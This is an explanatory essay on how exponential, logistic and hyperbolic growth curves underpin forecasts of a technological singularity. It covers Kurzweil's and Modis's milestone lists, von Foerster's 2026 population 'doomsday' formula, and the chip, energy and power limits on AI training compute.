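# Exponential growth and plateau arguments in forecasts of superintelligence

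## Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth, and the claims built on them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People have tried to forecast its arrival since the 1960s. Many of their forecasts start from exponential growth, in which computing power or some measure of what AI can do increases by a roughly constant percentage a year. They extend the trend to the point where it passes human level and conclude that machines will soon change the world faster than people can follow. The standard reply is that such growth can't last forever, because every exponential in nature ends in a plateau, a level at which growth has stopped or become negligible, as when bacteria run out of sugar or an epidemic runs out of people to infect.

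Both arguments depend on the shape of the growth curve, and most of the dispute involves three shapes. Each follows from a simple rule for how fast a quantity x grows at its current size.

### Three growth laws

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time:

dx/dt = rx

A quantity x grows exponentially when dx/dt = rx, where dx/dt is the speed at which x increases and r is the growth rate. If x doubles, it grows twice as fast. The solution is x = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is about 0.69/r, however large x has become. A quantity that grows 7% a year doubles about every ten years. An exponential eventually passes any given number, but it is finite at every date.

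Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

While x is a small fraction of K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows, giving the curve its S shape. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where x is half of K, and after that each year adds less than the year before. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg applies this curve to the growth of knowledge, taking K to be everything that can be known. If the universe holds a limited number of useful facts, the remaining ones get harder to find as more are discovered.

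Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential, and its simplest case is:

dx/dt = rx²

In hyperbolic growth, where dx/dt = rx², a quantity grows four times as fast when it doubles. Growing from x to 2x takes a time of 1/(2rx), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. The series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sums to 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Solving the equation gives the same result: x = 1/(r(T − t)), where T = 1/(rx₀) and x₀ is the starting quantity. The formula divides by zero at t = T, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

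Sandberg notes that growth in proportion to any power of x above 1, not only 2, reaches infinity at a finite date, while a power of exactly 1 gives the exponential. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen held that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, and so ruled out every power above 1. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold for all time to be useful. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take to mark the limits of the theories. The reply seems right, but it weakens forecasts based on a hyperbola. A good fit to past data is evidence that growth has been speeding up, but very weak evidence about what happens close to T.

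### Logarithmic axes and a worked comparison

On a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A logistic curve starts out straight and then levels off, while a hyperbola bends upwards.

An exponential curve has no particular point at which it takes off. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on ordinary axes the position of the apparent bend depends on the vertical scale. A fast exponential plotted from 1900 to 2000 seems to take off shortly before 2000, but if the plot is extended to 2050, the year 2000 falls in the flat part. This undermines the claim by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential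 trend becomes noticeable. To get a date from an exponential trend, a forecaster has to add a separate threshold, such as an estimate of the computing power of a human brain.

Hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, has a singular date, at which the curve goes to infinity. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Andrey Korotayev (2018) tells the two apart by plotting both the growing quantity and the time left until that date on logarithmic scales. A hyperbola then appears as a straight line and an exponential as a curve. He argues that, by this test, the series of milestones Kurzweil called exponential is hyperbolic.

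Exponential and logistic growth are much harder to tell apart. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 could grow exponentially without limit or logistically toward a ceiling of 1,000. Time is measured here in doubling times of the exponential.

| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
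| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five doubling times the exponential and logistic curves differ by 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide, even though the logistic is already halfway, in time, to its inflection point. Someone with data from only the first five doublings could not tell whether there was a ceiling, let alone where it was, because a ceiling of a million would also have given a value of 32. The gap is 20% after eight doubling times. After ten, the logistic has just passed its inflection point and stands at half the exponential's value.

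Raising the ceiling of a logistic curve tenfold postpones its inflection point by only 3.3 doubling times, and raising it a thousandfold postpones it by ten. If the doubling time is one year, a forecaster who misjudges the ceiling by a factor of a thousand therefore misdates the slowdown by a decade. A higher ceiling delays the slowdown even less when growth is hyperbolic. A hyperbola that starts at 1 and first doubles after one unit of time passes 1,000 just before two units are up, when an exponential with the same start and first doubling has reached about 4.

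### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" came into the subject through Ulam's obituary *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. He gave the idea one sentence and didn't suggest a date or mention thinking machines.

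In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument does not depend on a historical trend, but he thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

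In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) linked the word "singularity" to superhuman machines. He defined the Singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and thought the name fit because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He thought von Neumann had been referring only to ordinary progress, which without superhuman minds would end in a glut of technical riches. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He expected the Singularity within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

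Kurzweil based his forecast on the growth curve itself. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) holds that technological change is exponential, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure follows from his premise that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Doubling the rate in steps gives about 20,000 years, and a smooth curve gives about 15,000. Either way, half of the total falls in the century's last ten years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, reports the dates he has attached to the trend, 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can and 2045 for the Singularity.

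Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" with the function 1/x, which goes to infinity as x approaches zero. But he says explicitly that his own growth rates stay finite, though growth will look vertical to humans who have not merged with their machines. His Singularity is a very steep stretch of an exponential, and where such a stretch begins depends on the observer.

### What "singularity" means

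By Sandberg's count the literature holds nine meanings of "technological singularity". One is infinite progress in finite time, which he says few if any people find plausible. Another is the inflection point of a logistic curve, so the same word has served for a runaway and for the moment when things start to calm down. He finds three main groupings:

- Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. This is Kurzweil's sense.
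- Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge. This is Vinge's.
- Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop that leads to superintelligence. This is Good's.

The various definitions of the technological singularity all loosely describe a supposed future point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee or follow.

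The groupings matter because they need different evidence. Sandberg doubts that records of past growth can support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since neither has to develop from a process already under way. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that the three ideas are compatible only in their modest forms. Someone who extends today's trend in chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the world will remain predictable after that arrival and that much faster minds would not change the pace of chip-making.

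### Four claims about growth

The summary at the head of Kurzweil's 2001 essay runs from the history of technology to a rupture in human history in a single paragraph. On the way it makes four separate claims:

- Past growth was exponential.
- It will last long enough to matter.
- Growth in computing becomes growth in intelligence.
- The result is a sudden transformation.

None of these guarantees the next. Anyone with the data can check the shape of past growth, but they can't check how long the growth will last in the same way, because data from a quantity halfway to its inflection point look almost exactly like data from unlimited exponential growth.

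Moving from claims about computing to claims about intelligence requires a different kind of evidence. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. These two estimates differ by a factor of ten million, but at one doubling every eighteen months, computers would cover that difference in about 35 years. Exponential growth therefore turns huge errors about the computing power required into moderate errors about the date, but only if hardware is what is missing. More doublings may not help if nobody knows how to write the software, and Vinge expected the software to take many false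 starts after the hardware was ready.

A sudden transformation does not require exponential growth. Sandberg describes a case, which he credits to Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence improves by equal steps from a very low level. Because the range between a dull human and a brilliant one is narrow, the machines seem to make no progress for a long time and then cross the whole range quickly. Conversely, exponential growth in computing can produce only linear growth in ability, if ability rises by one fixed step for every tenfold increase in computing. The curve for computing would not show whether people will experience that growth in ability as a shock.

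### Two claims about plateaus

Hardly anyone disputes that growth must stop somewhere, but this is a weaker claim than saying it will stop before superintelligence. Sandberg argues that because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space a civilisation can reach in time t grows at most as t³, so any growth that consumes matter or energy must eventually slow to roughly that pace. This argument shows that exponential growth must end, but not that growth will plateau, since t³ keeps increasing. Kurzweil also accepts a limit, but expects his law to hold until intelligence has come close to "saturating" the matter and energy in our part of the universe. Such limits are a long way off. By Sandberg's figures, physics allows a system of one kilogram and one metre to store about 10⁴³ bits, some hundred doublings more than a one-terabyte drive holds.

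The stronger claim is that the ceiling lies below a particular threshold or only slightly above it. Whether a ceiling prevents or noticeably delays superintelligence depends on its height relative to that threshold. In the worked example, where the ceiling is 1,000, the exponential reaches a superintelligence threshold of 100 after 6.6 doubling times and the logistic after 6.8. If the threshold is 900, the exponential takes 9.8 doubling times and the logistic 13.1. If the threshold is above 1,000, the logistic never reaches it.

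Kurzweil's own parable about exponential growth also shows, perhaps unintentionally, that such growth must stop when it runs out of room. Lily pads on a lake double every few days. The owner leaves when they cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later the fish are dead and the pads cover the whole lake, with no space left to spread.

The law of accelerating returns, as Sandberg sets it out, already allows for individual technologies levelling off. A method like shrinking transistors delivers exponential growth until it is exhausted, and then another method takes over. A sceptic who points to one such plateau must also explain why no successor will come, or why it will come too late. Vinge did not believe progress would plateau, but he described how it might. He wrote that if engineers could not automate the design work required for increasingly complex hardware, performance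 curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The world would then have very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up".

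## Long historical records of technology and population

Kurzweil responds to the plateau argument by saying that a new technology takes over when an old one is exhausted. He bases this on two historical records, the price of computing over the twentieth century and a series of milestones that begins with the first living cells.

### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* argues that evolution speeds up because each stage uses what the previous one produced. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with the same feedback. As a technology becomes more effective, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds up its progress further. In his account, each method follows its own logistic curve, but growth across successive methods stays exponential.

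Kurzweil estimated that the first steps of life took billions of years. During the Cambrian explosion, when many animal body plans appeared, major changes took tens of millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* evolved in only hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a comparable change took a century or two, and by 2001 a few years. When Kurzweil plotted such events on logarithmic axes, with the time before the present on one and the time to the next event on the other, the points fell close to a straight line.

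The computing record is better evidence because speed and price are measurable. Kurzweil calculated how many instructions per second each of 49 calculators and computers delivered for $1,000 at constant prices, starting with the machines of the 1890 US census. They span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, applies only to integrated circuits. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years until 1966 and about one year by 2001, so the points bend upwards even on a logarithmic axis. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

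He derives it from a small model. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge in turn accumulates at a speed proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. If spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, then dW/dt = c₂NV. The growth rate then rises with N, which produces double exponential growth. (The final formula in Kurzweil's derivation has t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but the curve he fits to the 49 machines is a true double exponential.) The model assumes that a given amount of computing adds the same amount of knowledge however much people already know. If discoveries get harder to find, growth falls below this path unless spending makes up the difference.

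Critics compare technology to the rabbits of Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that technological evolution has almost unbounded resources, because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and because human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options. The historical record supports this reply less than he suggests. His computing example covers five successive technologies, which gives only four transitions, all in one industry. His other examples, such as computer memory, DNA sequencing and the number of internet hosts, were also growing fast when he wrote. Nobody would have picked computing as the model case if it had stalled in 1940. A fair test would need a list of technologies chosen by someone who didn't know how they turned out.

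### Modis and the missing milestones

A central graph in Kurzweil's 2005 book uses milestones that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis collected. Modis draws the opposite conclusion from them.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) pooled 302 events from fifteen timelines and looked for dates where they clustered, which gave him 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. He acknowledges that only twelve of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the material was slight, such as a biology professor's class assignment, and each specialist had favoured events from his or her own field.

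To turn dates into a measure of change, Modis assumes that a milestone's importance equals the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are about equally important, the change each brings is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. He fitted these values with an exponential and with the bell-shaped curve that describes the speed of logistic growth. The bell curve fitted slightly better, which he calls a weak argument. He puts more weight on the forecasts, which differ widely. Under the logistic curve, the next milestones come in 2033, 2078 and 2146. Under the exponential, they come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then every six days by 2022, with infinite change less than a year later.

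Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, returned to these dates in 2022. He wrote that exponential growth would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but nobody had seen any. Logistic growth still implied a milestone in about 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He took this as confirmation that there is no need for a singularity.

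Modis argued in 2012 that we can tell when a milestone is missing, because people recognise milestones at the time. The internet's significance became clear as it spread, and that of nuclear energy long before anyone had produced it. When an acquaintance told him that Facebook belonged on the list, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. His later work shows that this leaves room for judgement. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and expects the next around 2050. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023 and puts big data and social media in the same cluster. The new list has 14 entries and starts with the domestication of fire, so its forecasts come from a fresh fit. Still, the 2023 milestone comes ten years before the date the old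 logistic gave, and social media was already spreading around 2008, when the exponential required a milestone.

The 2026 list shows no slowdown yet either. Its last four dates are 1903, 1949, 1995 and 2023, which leaves gaps of 46, 46 and 28 years. The gaps have stopped halving, but they haven't started to lengthen. The decline Modis expects appears only in the part of the curve that extends past the data.

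A usable test would need a definition of a milestone that both sides accepted in advance. Modis's formula can't provide one, because the size of the latest milestone depends on when the next one comes. A cruder check still shows that the runaway version of the exponential forecast is wrong, since nobody counted world-changing events every six days in 2022. A milder acceleration and a slowdown both remain possible.

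### The same milestones as a hyperbola

Modis's graph shows exponential growth against the number of milestones, not against time. The change per milestone roughly doubles from one to the next, so each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before. Growth is therefore hyperbolic in time, which explains how an "exponential" fit could reach infinity around 2022.

Korotayev shows this directly. He converts each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes a hundredth of a milestone per year, and then searches for the final date that gives the best fit. The result is

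rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. By this formula, milestones came about once per billion years two billion years before 2029, once per millennium around the time of Christ and once per century around 1829. The fit accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate. Korotayev then repeated the exercise with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had used none of the same sources and often chose different events. The best date was 2027, and the formula was otherwise nearly identical.

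Two independent lists could agree to within two years because their compilers, even without shared sources, both remember recent events more readily than distant ones. The formula implies that each tenfold step closer to the final date contains the same number of milestones, about three and a half. Someone who remembers as many great events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, and as many again from the preceding nine thousand, will produce such a curve whatever actually happened, and its final date will lie close to the time of writing. Modis, playing devil's advocate, concedes that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the crowding of milestones near the present.

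The final date also depends on the method. Panov's own calculation gave 2004, and Modis's fit gives about 2022 for the list that Korotayev used to get 2029. Korotayev's formula puts the milestones after the internet at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026. Someone who believes the formula could choose the success of neural networks at image recognition in 2012 and the language model GPT-3 in 2020 as the first two, because the method has no rule against this.

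Korotayev had serious doubts about the milestone lists and many complaints about their dates and descriptions. He came to trust them partly because they agreed with each other and partly because the same formula describes world population growth. Population is stronger evidence because nobody chooses the data points for their importance. Based mainly on what happened to population, he thinks 2029 is near an inflection point and that the slowdown began decades earlier, so he does not expect the rate of progress to shoot up that year.

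### World population and 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual assumption in biology, that crowding slows a population's growth. This gives a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. The three researchers, from the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, proposed the reverse for humans. People can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

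dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k) × N

With k equal to 1 this is the simple hyperbolic law, dN/dt = a₀N². The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K is a constant and t₀ is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula had three constants and typically deviated by about 7% from nearly two thousand years of historical records. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in the middle of November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says that the day was von Foerster's birthday and that choosing it was a joke. The margin of error in von Foerster's paper was five and a half years either way.

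Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, the date when their formula makes population infinite. They noted that they themselves had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That figure is correct in calendar time, but each doubling in their formula takes about half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings were still to come.

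The table sets their formula against United Nations estimates, in billions of people at mid-year.

| Year | 1960 formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

The 1960 forecast that human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026 was good for thirty years, and if anything too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, based on the figure in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

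Korotayev dates the break much earlier, to the early 1970s, and the growth rates show why. The hyperbolic formula predicts growth of 1.6% a year in 1965 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth was a little above 2% in the late 1960s, then fell to about 1.7% by 1990. Because population had run ahead of the curve after the Second World War, the total was still close to the forecast in 1990, about twenty years after the underlying process had changed.

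Population growth slowed because people wanted fewer children. Von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children," Cohen told Gibbs. The standard explanation for the hyperbola, which Korotayev adopts, is a loop in which more people produce more inventions and better technology supports more people. Technology kept improving, but families had fewer children as living standards rose and death rates fell, so better technology no longer sped up population growth. Food and space had not run out, as they do for bacteria in a dish, so an estimate of how many people the Earth could feed would not have predicted the date of the slowdown.

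Von Foerster and his coauthors would probably not have been surprised. Their paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster meant the forecast tongue in cheek, to urge people to act before the planet's limits stopped population growth. By this account, von Foerster did not believe in doomsday, but that doesn't justify treating a close fit to a long record as a reason to trust a forecast of the next few decades.

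### The knee of the curve

A long fit can't show when growth will slow. Neither can Kurzweil's claim that technology is reaching the "knee" of an exponential, because the knee of a pure exponential moves with the scale of the chart. If the doubling time is one year, a vertical axis that covers 1,000 times the range puts the bend about ten years later.

Modis agrees, and defines the knee more loosely as the moment when growth that still looks exponential begins to have a serious impact on society. He tries to locate it on the logistic curve that he thinks every real exponential belongs to. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he argues that it can't come later than about 13% of the ceiling, because by then the logistic and the exponential differ by 15%, too much to be confused. It also can't come before about 10%, because a process that has achieved less than that is as vulnerable as a seedling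 that a rabbit could still eat. A trend at its knee would thus have only seven- to tenfold growth left. His examples in the 2012 chapter extend the range to fourteenfold, for cumulative US oil production, which stood at 7% of its fitted ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses.

The mathematics supports only the lower limit on remaining growth. If a curve still looks exponential, it is probably below 13% of its ceiling, so at least sevenfold growth remains. The claim that at most ten- or fourteenfold growth remains rests on the seedling and a few examples, and Modis's population figures contradict it. His fit to the years since 1950 levels off at around 9 billion. His fit to the whole period since the time of Christ has a ceiling of 1,750 billion, around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of 75% either way. In 1850, when the population explosion was already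 under way, the world had 1.2 billion people. That is 13% of the lower ceiling and less than a tenth of 1% of the higher one. The rule can't be applied without knowing the ceiling, and the ceiling is what is in dispute.

Modis has also tended to predict ceilings too early. In 2012 he said that US internet use had reached its limit at 72% of the population and that the boom was over for the time being. More than 90% of Americans are now online. US oil output, after a long decline, has since risen to record levels with shale drilling.

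### Airspeed and the end of a succession

Kurzweil's examples leave out successions of technologies that stopped, as happened with aircraft speed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits and then moved to a better one, as Kurzweil's law requires. The last, the ramjet, reached a maximum of about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor. An observer in 1960 could have expected another successor because better technologies had been replacing older ones for half a century.

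Faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967, but it falls outside the record for ordinary jet aircraft and did not lead to a faster generation of them. A successor therefore has to be worth its cost as well as physically possible. Kurzweil assumes that spending will rise, so his model leaves out the condition about cost.

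Modis gives a more general account of such endings, in which a chain of logistic curves adds up to a larger logistic curve with its own ceiling. For example, Italy built its railways in three waves and chemists discovered the stable elements in four, and in each case one larger logistic describes the whole series. Modis also proposes that product life cycles get shorter as the larger curve nears its ceiling, which would serve as a warning sign. A labourer who notices that the names on the computer boxes he loads change three times as often as they used to could infer that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil takes the same observation, a shrinking interval between one technology and the next, as his main evidence of acceleration, so we cannot tell from a record of intervals which of them is right.

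It is no safer to assume that a trend is about to end. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of official solar power forecasts, which predicted year after year that installations would level off, even as they kept growing. United Nations projections similarly showed falling birth rates levelling off, but the rates kept falling. Astral Codex Ten recommends studying the process that drives a trend. For example, a good engineer could have calculated the top speed of a ramjet, and a good economist could have foreseen that no government would pay for the next step.

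The essay recommends Lindy's law for processes that nobody understands. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that a trend will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. It gives a middle estimate with a very wide spread. Pilots had been raising the official airspeed record for seventy years when an American SR-71 reached about 3,530 km/h in 1976. Lindy's law would then have given roughly even odds of seventy more years of faster aircraft, but the 1976 record still stands.

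## The growth of computing, and the limits of chips, power, data and money

How long computing keeps growing depends as much on budgets as on physics. Aircraft stopped getting faster when nobody would pay for a successor to the ramjet. In computing, people have so far paid for each new technology needed to continue the growth, and AI companies now spend several times more on each new generation of models.

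### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

In 1965 the chemist Gordon Moore noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. The revised forecast has held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that analysts now use as a unit of computing power, had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years. Part of the increase came from using a much larger piece of silicon, and chipmakers have needed ever more researchers to keep up the pace.

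For about thirty years a second rule, Dennard scaling, made each doubling more valuable. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by the same factor k, it switches k times faster, uses 1/k² as much power and takes up 1/k² as much area. A chip packed with smaller transistors therefore runs faster and gets no hotter. The rule broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage without too much current leaking through transistors that were switched off. Clock speeds have risen little since. The H100 runs at 1.83 GHz, about half the clock speed of a fast desktop processor from 2005. Designers now get most extra performance by having chips do more operations at once, which suits AI because training consists mostly of very large matrix multiplications.

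*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that energy efficiency, measured in operations per joule, doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. It also reports that in the early 2000s the industry projected that leakage would become the largest part of a chip's power use within the decade. A new shape of transistor, the FinFET, then cut leakage by orders of magnitude, and by 2014 leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy. This supports Kurzweil's view that engineers find a way round each obstacle, but the doubling time did not go back to 1.5 years.

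Prices show a similar pattern, with computing per dollar still growing but no longer at an accelerating rate. In Kurzweil's record, it was doubling every year by 2001, and the doubling time was getting shorter. *Trends in AI*, a set of growth rates that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Another Epoch AI analysis uses a rate of 35% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Neither figure measures quite what Kurzweil measured, but if the growth rate had kept rising as he expected, the doubling time would now be well under a year.

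### What drove training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Across AI models generally, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010. It estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Data on the leading companies' runs since early 2025 are scarce, so the evidence that the trend continued through 2026 is weaker than the evidence for earlier years.

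Most of the growth in compute came from higher spending. The cost of a leading training run has grown 3.5-fold a year and its compute fivefold, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing as it did the year before. On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth factors because they multiply, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth (log 3.5 / log 5) and cheaper computing for the rest.

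Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 another way. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. By this split, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth, more chips for two-fifths and longer runs for a third. The two calculations agree fairly well, since extra chips and longer runs both cost money.

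Rising budgets have contributed more to the growth of training compute than better chips have, so sceptics who cite the slowing of Moore's law as proof that AI will plateau are citing the smaller factor. If chips had stopped improving in 2020, the same rise in budgets would still have made training compute grow 3.5-fold a year. But this dependence on spending makes the growth more fragile than a chart of steady doublings suggests. If budgets stopped rising, a tenfold increase in training compute would take almost six years instead of 17 months.

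The total supply of AI computing power is already growing more slowly than training compute. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only while the leading companies take a rising share of that supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow no faster than the world's total.

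### The energy floor

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0 alone.

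An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for an operation on 16-bit numbers, about 250 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The real gap is much smaller, because each operation erases many bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that computing would reach the limit in 15 to 60 years if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years. At the slower rate of improvement since 2000, it would take 26 to 103 years, which puts the date between 2042 and about 2119.

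Ho and colleagues estimated a nearer limit, for CMOS, the type of silicon circuit in nearly all of today's chips. They added two energy costs:

- **Switching transistors.** A bit stored at Landauer's minimum would be unreliable, so they allow 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, and 30 to 3,000 switches for an operation on 4-bit numbers.
- **Charging wires.** This cost is C × L × N × V², where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires and V the voltage. The capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007, so most of the savings would have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages.

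A simulation that repeatedly drew a value for each quantity at random from its plausible range gave a central estimate that CMOS can become about 200 times more efficient than the H100, with a typical error of a factor of five either way. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, it would reach that ceiling about 21 years after the H100's release, in roughly 2043. A fivefold error in the ceiling would move that date by only six years.

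The energy limit also sets a minimum price for computing. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over a five-year life. If the chips were free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper at the H100's efficiency, and about 2,300 times cheaper at the CMOS limit. If performance per dollar grew 49% a year, it would reach that limit in 19 years, so at present electricity prices these gains would also end in the early 2040s.

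The usual reply is that a different kind of chip will take over. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out several alternatives, including analogue chips, chips that compute with light, and designs that merge memory with processing. The most radical is reversible computing, in which a circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs. Such a circuit erases nothing, so Landauer's limit does not apply, and it can recover most of the energy that an ordinary chip turns into heat. Ho and colleagues consider this very hard to do in digital CMOS, but engineers would have about twenty years to find a successor. The efficiency limit also applies only to operations per joule, so anyone who can get more electricity can still do more operations.

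### Electric power

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the power that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need in 2030. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would require 5,000 times as much computation, but chips would be four times more efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would halve the energy again, and the run would last three times as long. The power needed would therefore rise about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts, compared with the 477 gigawatts that American power stations produce on average.

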